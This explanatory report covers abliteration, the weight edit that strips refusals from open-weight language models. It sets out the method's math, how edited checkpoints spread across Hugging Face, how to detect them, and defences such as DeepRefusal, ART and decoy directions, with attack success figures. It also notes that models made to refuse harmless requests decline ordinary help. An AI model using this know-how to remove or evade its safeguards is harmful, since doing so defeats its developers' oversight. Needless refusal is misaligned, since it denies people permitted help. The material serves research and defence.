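# Abliterated Rebuilds and Defended Releases of Open-Weight Models: How to Tell Them Apart

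## The four kinds of checkpoint that can share a name

Abliteration edits a language model's weights to remove most of its refusals without retraining it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make the edit and upload the result. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) put the number of models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" on Hugging Face at more than 6,500 in July 2026. A smaller, newer body of research defends against abliteration by changing a model before publication so that the edit fails or makes the model give wrong answers. Abliterated models and models from this research can end up with similar names.

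A file called "ModelX-abliterated" may be what its name suggests, a copy of ModelX from which a third party has removed the refusals. But the edit may have failed, or nobody may have made it, in which case the file is just ModelX under another name. Or the publisher of ModelX may have prepared it for this edit, and then the file's fluent answers may be wrong by design. The uploader chose the name, and the hosting site is in a weak position to check it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), such sites can struggle even to identify the models that break their own content policies. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about how such models are made and what the edit changes.

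### What an open release contains

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can alter or withdraw the model at any time. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up that control by offering the weights for download and, as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out, also cannot see how people use the copies.

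Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, turns it into a chat model. Developers usually add refusal training, which teaches the chat model to decline requests they consider harmful. Name endings such as "-Instruct", "-Chat" and "-it" usually mark a model that has gone through the later stages, and "-Base" often marks one that has not.

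Inside the model, each token (a word or a piece of one) becomes a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values for a given input the activations. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with many dimensions, so it can have directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it.

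### What abliteration removes

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the average activations of chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the direction in which the two averages differ. In 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations made the models comply with many harmful instructions they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

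Arditi and colleagues then made the change permanent by editing the weights. Let W be a matrix that writes into the residual stream, and let r be the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers and scaled to length one. The edit replaces W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The term rᵀW is a row of numbers that measures how far each column of W points along r. Multiplying r by that row gives a matrix containing only those components, and subtracting this matrix from W removes them. Since rᵀr equals 1, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)(rᵀW) = 0, so the output of W′ has no component in the refusal direction for any input. Once every matrix that writes into the residual stream has been changed this way, the model can no longer produce the refusal signal.

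As a two-by-two example, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and let W have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Then rᵀW is (3, 4), and the matrix to subtract, r(rᵀW), has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2). The second row is four thirds of the first, so the matrix has rank one. The subtracted matrix has rank one at any size, because every row of r(rᵀW) is a multiple of rᵀW. Abliteration may alter almost all of the nearly 17 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but r and rᵀW, two lists of 4,096 numbers each, describe the whole change.

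An investigator can look for abliteration in the weight difference, which is each weight matrix of a reference checkpoint (a trusted copy of the parent model) minus the matching matrix of the candidate. For a clean abliteration, this difference equals r(rᵀW) and has rank one. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) measured how much of the weight difference a single rank-one component accounts for, from 0 to 1, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. An abliterated Qwen3 chat model scored 1.0 against its true parent.

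A high score is good evidence that a file differs from its parent in a simple way, but it does not prove that anyone removed refusal. Safety training can also leave a low-rank change, so an edit that strengthens refusal can score high too. The score was also high in six ordinary fine-tunes of Qwen models that Hurtado examined. Further evidence is needed to show what the difference does.

The edit leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, before the edit and 79.8 after it. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, in this model from 61.8 to 59.5. They suggest that the test's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. The edited models also still followed instructions, and sometimes refused harmful requests when a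 system prompt (the standing text placed before a conversation) told them to avoid harmful content. For Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate, or the share of harmful requests judged to have succeeded, was 79.9% with no system prompt and 22.6% with the model's default one, which contains such an instruction. An abliterated model can therefore look safe because of its system prompt.

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not carry over to models they had not tested. Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent ones, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for 11 sets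 of requests that a model might decline, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Removing the safety direction largely ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human.

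The downloaded file may have been abliterated even if it still refuses some requests. The same is true if the weight difference is not exactly rank one, because a tool that removes several directions leaves a difference of higher rank, though still low compared with the size of the matrix.

### The four states

Checkpoints fall into four kinds, depending on whether the publisher built in a defence against abliteration and whether someone later abliterated the model. An undefended release is a model published with ordinary safety training but no such defence. An abliterated rebuild is an undefended release that a third party has abliterated and uploaded. A defended release is a model that its publisher changed before release so that abliteration fails or works less well. An attacked defended model is a defended release that someone has since abliterated. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) compares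 all four in one set of experiments, labelling them M₀, M₀-a, D₀ and D₀-a.

| State | Does it refuse harmful requests? | Can its answers be trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended release | Yes, in most cases | As far as those of any ordinary model |
| Abliterated rebuild | Mostly not | Nearly as far as the parent's on ordinary tasks; errors on hazardous ones vary widely by model |
| Defended release | Yes, in most cases | Much like the undefended release, with small losses on some models |
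| Attacked defended model | Depends on the defence: refusal may survive, or it may be gone | Not on hazardous tasks, if the defence trains in wrong answers |

The entries for trust rest mainly on Russinovich's experiments, which cover a defence of the second type, one that does not prevent the loss of refusal but corrupts the answers that follow. Russinovich asked eight models for chemical and biological procedures after an attack had removed their refusals. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each answer contained a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Without the defence, the share of fatally flawed answers ranged from about 2% for gemma-4-31B to 45% for gpt-oss-20b, so an ordinary abliterated rebuild can also be badly wrong, though unintentionally. In the seven models where the defence met its targets, the share after an attack was 51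 to 90%.

Those figures depend on an automated judge. An expert rechecked a sample of its verdicts, confirming about 86% of the fatal ones and finding flaws in many answers that the judge had passed. The error rate of ordinary rebuilds is therefore probably higher than the automated figures. Recalibrating on the expert's verdicts roughly halved the estimated effect of the defence, but the effect remained positive on the audited models that had met the targets.

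The four kinds of checkpoint are hard to tell apart from the file because they resemble each other in pairs. Russinovich's defended releases refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate as the originals, so a conversation would hardly distinguish a defended release from an undefended one. After abliteration both kinds answer, and the wrong answers show no visible sign of being wrong. Asking the model a few forbidden questions may show whether it refuses, but reveals much less about whether its parent had a defence.

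If nothing else is known about a checkpoint named "ModelX-abliterated", the most likely of the four states is an abliterated rebuild of an undefended release. Almost all known abliterated models derive from releases with no defence against the edit, and Russinovich has released none of the defended checkpoints from these experiments. The most likely state could change as soon as a large publisher adopts a defence.

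### Two terms that mislead

An "undefended" model has had safety training, but nobody has tried to make its refusals withstand a change to the weights. All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied were undefended in this sense, and before the edit they refused nearly all the harmful requests put to them. A pretrained model with no refusal training may answer a harmful request without being edited, but it belongs to none of the four states. The same is true of a chat model that someone has retrained on compliant answers. Uploaders may call either of these, or an abliterated model, "uncensored", but only abliteration involves the equation above.

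"Base model" causes more trouble, because it has at least three meanings in current use. The oldest is the pretrained model, before instruction tuning. A second is whatever released model a study starts from. The registry in *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of provenance within families of open-weight models, lists gemma-3-4b-it as "base", although the "-it" suffix stands for "instruction-tuned". Joad and colleagues likewise call a chat model the "base model" before they intervene on it. Hurtado uses both meanings in one sentence, contrasting a pretrained "-Base" model with the candidate's "true instruct base".

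Mixing up these checkpoints can make the evidence of abliteration less clear. When Hurtado compared the abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained model instead of its chat parent, the rank-one share fell from 1.0 to 0.77 because the weight difference also included the changes from instruction tuning. The detector still flagged the file in this case.

The third meaning comes from the hosting site. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field called base_model, in which the uploader names the model the file came from. The field covers fine-tuned models, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), copies at lower numerical precision, and merges of several models. The site infers which of these relationships applies unless the uploader states it. In *Add base_model*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c told an uploader that the company had opted to use the field "for everything" and that it should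 name the most immediate parent. The uploader pointed out in the same thread that a lower-precision copy of a merge cannot record both the model it copies and the models that went into the merge.

The researcher's file may be a repack, a copy of "ModelX-abliterated" that somebody converted to a smaller format and uploaded from another account. If the uploader followed the staff member's advice, they correctly declared "ModelX-abliterated" as the base model. A researcher who uses that declared base model as the reference checkpoint will be comparing one abliterated file with another. The weights will differ by little except rounding, so the comparison will not reveal the edit. The researcher needs to compare the file with the published ModelX, which is one step further back in the lineage (the chain of parents and modifications from which the file came), or with an equally trustworthy copy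 of that model.

### The question to put to a file

The researcher needs to determine which of the four states a checkpoint is in. This involves two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether anyone removed refusal. A trusted copy of the parent helps a good deal here, because the edit changes both the weights and the model's behaviour, and an investigator can test for each change separately.

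The second half is whether the parent had a defence, which the equation cannot show. If D is a matrix from a defended release, abliteration turns it into D − r(rᵀD). The weight difference from that release is r(rᵀD), which has rank one, just as it would for an undefended parent. An outsider could look for a defence by comparing the release with its undefended original, but in the setting Russinovich assumes, the publisher keeps the original private because a public copy would void the defence. The outsider would then have to rely on what the publisher discloses about the parent, or check the file's answers against facts established elsewhere.

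## How abliterated checkpoints are produced and copied

An abliterated model often passes through several accounts before anyone runs it. For example, one user edits ModelX and uploads the result as "ModelX-abliterated", and another converts the upload to a smaller format. The converted file may then be added to a local model registry, a service from which software on a user's computer fetches models by name. A developer may then build an application on the model. Information about the model's origin can be lost at each step.

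The most detailed survey of this chain is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The security company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected every repository (the page and folder in which an account publishes a model) from 15 prolific accounts. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected about 30% as false hits and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repacks, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

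GPT-5 made a single pass, and 10a Labs did not compare its verdicts with human ones, so the size of the error in these totals is unknown. The totals include retrained models as well as abliterated ones.

### Producers

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 "producers", its name for accounts that publish originals. Of these, 61% had published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals.

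Producing an original became much easier in November 2025 with the spread of Heretic, a program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates abliteration. Before then, a producer needed a working knowledge of a language model's internals. With Heretic, abliteration can take a few minutes, according to WXXI News. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, more than half of that month's originals. Average output rose from about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

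Heretic probably does not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, other methods produced about 155 originals a month, well above the earlier 89. 10a Labs also points to the growing range of models available to edit. In early 2024, 1% of new uncensored models were built from Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025, the share was 55%, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family.

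The pages of many originals give little information about how the model was made. For 21% of the originals, 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in the metadata (the tags, description and other details attached to a repository). It could recognise another 17% as abliterations but could not identify the tool. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 548 abliterated models, of which only 180 came with a reference to the script that made them. Without knowing the tool, an investigator cannot tell in advance whether to expect one removed direction or several.

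Knowing the parent model does not identify a specific file either. Abliterlitics, a project that compares abliterated models, selected 23 public variants of Google's Gemma 4 E4B by popularity and recency, and noted that there might be more. Some producers also combine methods. For example, the maker of a Mistral variant commissioned by Venice.ai used both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, another name for the kind of weight edit used in abliteration. The weight difference from the published Mistral model would include both changes, so it need not have rank one.

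### Redistributors

Many uploads are too large for a home computer. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. 10a Labs uses the term "redistributors" for accounts that convert other people's uncensored models, usually to formats such as GGUF or MLX.

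The people who edit models are mostly not the people who convert them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of producers also redistribute. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repacks. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. Triangle104 made 936, choosing models whose names or metadata contained uncensoring keywords. RichardErkhov made 364 incidentally, as part of a conversion operation that has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

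An account can convert a file without checking that the edit worked. If "ModelX-abliterated" is an untouched copy of ModelX, an account that chooses files by keyword may still repack it under the same wrong name. A second repository with that name may therefore add no independent evidence about the file's origin.

Compressing an uncensored model by rounding its weights does not restore refusal. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 12 compressed uncensored models. About 68% of the replies contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, compared with 72% for the original models. A compressed copy is nearly as good as the original for a user, but it is less useful to an investigator because rounding destroys the original's exact weights.

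Repacks outnumber originals 2.4 to 1, but they are unevenly spread. Other accounts made about 1,800 repacks of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, more than nine for each. Without that producer's originals and their repacks, the ratio would be about 1.9 to 1. 10a Labs could not determine which published model was the source for 777 of the repositories it collected. Most of these were repacks of models with custom names and no base model in their metadata. An investigator with such a file has no obvious reference checkpoint to compare it with.

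### Registries and applications

Uncensored models also spread from Hugging Face to other hosting sites. Lin and colleagues searched five of these sites for the account and model names of the 11,598 uncensored models they had identified. They found 3,826 of them (33%), mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Because the search relied on names, it would have missed renamed copies.

Ollama is the main registry for application developers. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Ollama appears in the introductory documentation of 43% of them, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. An Ollama entry has its own short name and can include a system prompt. A system prompt can restore many refusals, as the Llama-2 results showed, so the same weights may behave differently when they come from a registry.

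Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama, which makes models easier to install, but the evidence is mainly that the timing matches. About 30% of the applications use one model family, Dolphin, which is available in Ollama by default.

Users of an application may not be able to tell which model it runs. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, offered two Dolphin repacks under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues identified them from users' discussions on the service's Discord channel. They drew on settings pages, online discussions and network traffic to find 52 web applications that ran uncensored models. About 79% of the applications used more than one model, and 71% offered at least one that was closed or still had its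 safety training. An answer from one of these applications is therefore weak evidence about any particular checkpoint.

Hosted services give investigators even less evidence. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified versions of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser or an API. Customers don't receive the weights, so they can test only the model's behaviour.

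### When the original disappears

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication. The same is true of an abliterated rebuild. If "ModelX-abliterated" disappears from Hugging Face, the repacks in other accounts and registries still work because each contains a complete set of weights. 10a Labs therefore argues that removing originals does little to reduce the supply.

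Deleting the original abliterated checkpoint makes the remaining copies harder to investigate. A repack's page may still name "ModelX-abliterated" as its parent, but the link no longer leads to a file. Any description of the edit that existed only on the deleted page is also lost. An investigator can still compare the repack with the published ModelX, but the difference will combine the abliteration, any further training by the producer and the rounding from the conversion. With the full-precision abliterated checkpoint, the investigator could have separated the producer's changes from the redistributor's.

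Some repacks are missing more than one ancestor, since the deleted original may have been made from a merge or fine-tune that is also no longer online. Chains of this length are not rare on Hugging Face in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models modified at least twice account for 7% of downloads.

The redistributor Triangle104 and its models also disappeared from Hugging Face soon after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of the account's 936 repacks persist elsewhere, but it does not say how many. Three accounts made more than half of all the repacks, so 10a Labs expects changes at a few large redistributors to affect availability more than similar action against producers. Closing those accounts would also delete many pages that record where a repack came from.

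### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the number of uncensored or abliterated models range from a few thousand to more than 15,000. The estimates cover different periods and count different things.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories for keywords, up to September 9, 2025. After models of other types were filtered out, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts remained. The keywords included "uncensored" and "abliterat", but also "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay". A role-play model may well have had its refusals removed, but a keyword match does not establish that. More than half of the repositories used the GGUF format, so repacks make up a large part of the total.

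Lin and colleagues began with a similar search but judged the results differently. They gathered 17,104 models, most by searching for 15 terms, and linked each to the models and datasets it was derived from. Their program, UFinder, converted every description into a list of numbers. It then combined each model's list with those of its neighbours in the network, giving some neighbours more weight than others. They trained it on 1,218 models labelled as uncensored and 1,218 labelled as censored, then used it to classify the rest.

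This can catch models whose pages do not mention uncensoring, such as ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Its page does not describe any safety measures or their removal, but its metadata lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material. UFinder classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. However, the labels came largely from the same descriptions and tags that UFinder read, so the score partly measures agreement with what uploaders had declared. A test of behaviour provides more independent support. The 84 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 69% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 censored models.

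The resulting total of 11,598 is still a poor estimate of the number of abliterated models. The most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model with no refusal training to remove. About three quarters of the entries are compressed copies. Lin and colleagues identified only 548 models as abliterated, though some of the compressed copies must have been made from abliterated models.

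| Source | Data up to | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | Pretrained models without safeguards, fine-tunes, abliterations, merges and repacks |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | Keyword matches, including role-play models and repacks |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repacks | Keyword matches that GPT-5 classed as uncensored, including fine-tunes |
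| WXXI News | May 2026 | More than 6,000 models | Models listed on Hugging Face as abliterated |

Newer figures are still inconclusive. Stokel-Walker's count of more than 6,500 in July 2026 depends on how uploaders tagged their models. One online catalogue, updated hourly, lists more than 15,000 models from over 3,600 authors, but these include custom fine-tunes and repacks.

WXXI News reports that Hugging Face had about 600 abliterated models in 2024, a tenth of the number in May 2026. It also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, which found that abliterated models now outnumber models uncensored by other methods. In data Lin and colleagues collected in mid-2025, uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning were still about three times as common as those they identified as abliterated.

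None of these figures is a count of distinct edited models. If one producer abliterates ModelX and four accounts repack the result, there are five repositories but only one abliteration. A single repository can also hold several files at different precisions. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, excludes GGUF and MLX repacks from its count of derivatives to avoid this inflation.

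Download counts don't show how many people use a model. According to *The ATOM Report*, automated systems and repeated downloads inflate the counts, while a large deployment may need only one download. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, not many more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

It is also uncertain how many of the counted models comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Sokhansanj chose the 20 from models that appeared to be modified, favouring large and recent ones, so the result does not describe all 8,608 repositories. The classification also did not check accuracy, so a fluent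 answer that was wrong by design would probably have counted as compliance.

### Why people make and use them

Weidmann developed Heretic for political reasons. In the WXXI News report, Weidmann objects that a very small group of companies decides what AI models may say, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Weidmann is also working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites take abliterated models down. Other users simply want fewer refusals, since safety training sometimes makes models decline harmless requests.

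Security researchers and police have more specific uses for these models. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Abliteration.ai sells access for offensive security work, adversarial testing and tests of AI agents. Its co-founder told reporters that defenders need to reproduce attackers' behaviour to keep up. According to SC Media, some security firms agree that such models are useful, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Abliteration.ai had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it had limited ability to confirm that its customers were defenders.

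Model descriptions suggest that security is a minor purpose. Lin and colleagues sorted their 11,598 models by the functions that uploaders had declared, counting a model more than once if it had several. They found 3,446 models for sexual or other adult role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. For the largest group, 5,056 models, uploaders declared only uncensored content in general.

Some people also seek out uncensored models for criminal purposes. WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room for ISIS supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 posts on three underground forums that referred to 61 uncensored models, some with instructions for building a substitute for a paid criminal chatbot. These cases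 don't show how common this is or how much the models help.

Estimates of the malicious share of applications differ widely. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications it surveyed, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous and had no category for harmless uses. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications by hand. The reviewers considered most benign and 14, about 6%, malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. The two surveys cover different periods and define "malicious" differently, so the higher figure does not show that misuse has increased.

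Evidence of malicious intent is more likely to be in an application than in its model. 10a Labs found that the hacking tools it examined were conventional programs built on redistributed models, whose weights the developers had not changed further. The programs' harmful purpose came from the prompts, connected tools and interface. A criminal's tool and a security laboratory could therefore be running the same checkpoint.

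## Releases built so that refusal survives the edit

Abliteration estimates a model's refusal direction and then removes it from the weights. A publisher can interfere with either step. Some defences train the model to refuse even when the direction is missing. Others plant a misleading signal for the abliteration tool to find, or shrink the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts until little is left to estimate. None of these defences relies on decoy answers, the deliberately wrong answers used in Russinovich's experiments.

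Each defence also changes the weights in its own way. Researchers usually harden a copy of a model that is already public, so an investigator may well compare the hardened copy with the original. The comparison will show differences even if nobody has abliterated the file, and some of them look a lot like abliteration.

### Training refusal to outlast the direction

Most chat models refuse in the same few stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one easily removed signal. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses explicitly and gives a short ethical reason. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and two small Qwen2.5 models on these examples, along with 5,711 ordinary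 instructions and answers to keep the models useful.

The researchers then abliterated each model, choosing the direction whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. Another language model judged the replies to 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusal after abliteration, ordinary version | Refusal after abliteration, extended-refusal version |
|---|---|---|
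| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier used as a second judge, scored the three defended models between 89.3% and 94.6%. The training itself lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Abliteration then damaged the defended models more than the ordinary ones. The defended Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and about a tenth of its replies were no longer coherent.

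Why the defence works is less clear. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over many dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the centres of the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Abliteration reduced this distance by 38% in the ordinary 1.5B Qwen model and by only 13% in the defended one. But the distance left after abliteration does not match how often a model refuses. The ordinary Llama-2 kept a distance of 83 and refused about a fifth of the requests, while the defended version ended at 61 and refused over nine tenths.

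Abu Shairah and colleagues describe their method as fine-tuning but do not say whether they trained all the weights or only an adapter. If they trained all the weights, the difference between the defended and original weights may not necessarily have low rank. The defended models are easier to recognise from their refusals than from their weights, because they explain a topic before declining to help.

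Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, rehearse the attack during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, first computes the refusal direction r. During fine-tuning it selects each layer with a probability of one half, and each token within a selected layer with the same probability. There it erases the direction from the activation h:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

The model must still refuse, so it learns to rebuild the refusal signal from what is left. Some training examples also start with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to stop and refuse.

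After Xie and colleagues' training, attacks with the refusal direction erased succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 92.5%, and never on Gemma-7B, down from 78.9%. On Llama-2-7B, they still succeeded 36.9% of the time. Knowledge scores barely changed, but all four trained models did worse on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten. Llama-3-8B dropped from 6.89 to 5.94, and the defended model also refused 28.5% of prompts designed to catch needless refusals.

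The result depends heavily on the settings. When Xie and colleagues lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time. At a probability of 1, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused almost half of the prompts in the needless-refusal test. When they computed a separate direction for each layer, the attack succeeded 77.4% of the time. Their code is public, so others could train DeepRefusal models that are much weaker than the ones in the paper.

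DeepRefusal trains a low-rank adapter. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed, adds a product BA to it, and trains only B, which has 16 columns, and A, which has 16 rows. If a publisher merges the adapter into the weights, W becomes W + BA, which differs from the original by a matrix of rank at most 16. Abliterating the merged model subtracts a rank-one matrix, so an investigator who compares the attacked model with the undefended original would find a difference of rank up to 17.

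Several groups have built "tamper-resistant" models, which are meant to stay safe when an attacker retrains them on harmful examples. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such models, both based on Llama-3.1-8B, against a different threat, abliteration. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised attack success from 0% to 96% for the model defended with SEAM and from 4% to 62% for the one defended with TAR. A model card's description of a checkpoint as tamper-resistant may therefore not cover abliteration.

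Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is a defence that abliterates a temporary copy of the model at every training step. It edits the layer where the edit most helps an attacker, then adjusts the real model so that the edited copy becomes less likely to produce harmful text. ART can be used alone or added to another defence. Alone, it cut attack success from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma model also began to refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

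These figures look worse than those for DeepRefusal, partly because Kuo and colleagues hold the defense to a stricter test. In their main experiments, a request counts as answered if any of the differently edited versions of the model answers it, with up to 96 versions for the 8B model. An uploader usually publishes one edited version, which would answer fewer requests. Even so, ART leaves a large gap between the attacked model and the intact one. ART updates the model's weights as a whole and doesn't limit the rank of the change, so a comparison with the original may show no simple pattern.

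### Misleading the tool

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the existing refusal mechanism unchanged and is designed to make abliteration tools miss it. Each of the thousands of neurons in a language model's layer reads the residual stream through its own rows of weights and writes back through its own column. DDO picks the neurons that write most weakly, because changing them affects the model least, and changes their weights so that they read the refusal direction r and write along a decoy direction u, at right angles to r.

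Let a be the amount of refusal signal that reaches such a neuron. In the Llama-3 version the neuron adds this much along u:

s · βa² · σ(βa)

Here s and β are fixed positive numbers that set the strength, and σ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. The switch suppresses the output when a is negative, and the output grows with the square of a when a is large and positive. A harmful request therefore gets a strong push along u, while a harmless one gets little.

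Suppose that harmful and harmless requests differ by 3 units along the true refusal direction, and that the decoy adds a difference of 30 along u. The tool sees a combined difference of (3, 30), which becomes roughly (0.1, 0.995) when scaled to length one. The cosine similarity between this estimate and the true refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the tool removes mostly decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound on this overlap:

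overlap ≤ refusal signal / (decoy strength − all other signal)

In the example, the bound is 3 / (30 − 3), or about 0.11. The bound describes only the direction the tool picks, so experiments are needed to establish whether the model will keep refusing.

Random decoys lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B only from 85.1% to 72.3% in those experiments. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tune the decoy directions against a simulated attack, which takes about two minutes on one GPU for each choice of settings. The tuned version lowered attack success from 85% to 1.8% under the standard attack. Under Heretic, the automated tool behind many recent uploads, attack success fell from 88.7% to 18%, counting the most successful of 200 trials. Against attackers who adapt to the defended model, it reached 65% in the worst case. The 1.8% and 18% figures come from a version with one edited neuron per layer,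 while the 65% figure comes from a different checkpoint with eight groups of neurons.

Stronger attacks undo much of the protection that all these defences provide. DDO's main advantage over the defences that Muhamed and colleagues compared it with is that it trains faster. RepBend, the best of those defences, limited attack success to 58% in the worst case and 1.3% under Heretic, but one training run took about five hours in their tests on other models. On five more model families, DDO kept attack success under the standard attack at 8% or lower. The defended Llama-3 lost half a point on MT-Bench and answered 91.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 94.8%.

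DDO changes very little in the files. For each edited neuron, it alters one row in each of two reading matrices and one column in the writing matrix. A matrix with only one non-zero row or column has rank one, so a measure of how close a difference is to rank one, such as Hurtado's, could give DDO's changes a high score even though nobody has removed refusal. The writing matrix helps to tell the two methods apart, because DDO leaves nearly every column unchanged, while abliteration usually alters nearly all of them.

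An optional repair step makes defended releases harder to tell apart from abliterated rebuilds, because it looks like abliteration in the weights. To reduce needless refusals, Muhamed and colleagues find a direction v associated with them and replace W with W − v(vᵀW), which is the abliteration equation with a different direction. They apply it to the attention and neuron output matrices, which abliteration also edits, and to the token embeddings. The repaired model is slightly more resistant to the standard attack, at 1.0%.

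Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal instead of drowning it out. The method, AMRA, looks for the main directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in the output of each writing matrix. With a single direction r, the edit is

W′ = W − r(rᵀW) + a(rᵀW)

The first two terms are ordinary abliteration. The third puts a random vector a, the alias, where the refusal signal used to be. This edit alone would leave later layers unable to detect refusal, so AMRA also corrects the matrices that read the residual stream so that they respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal.

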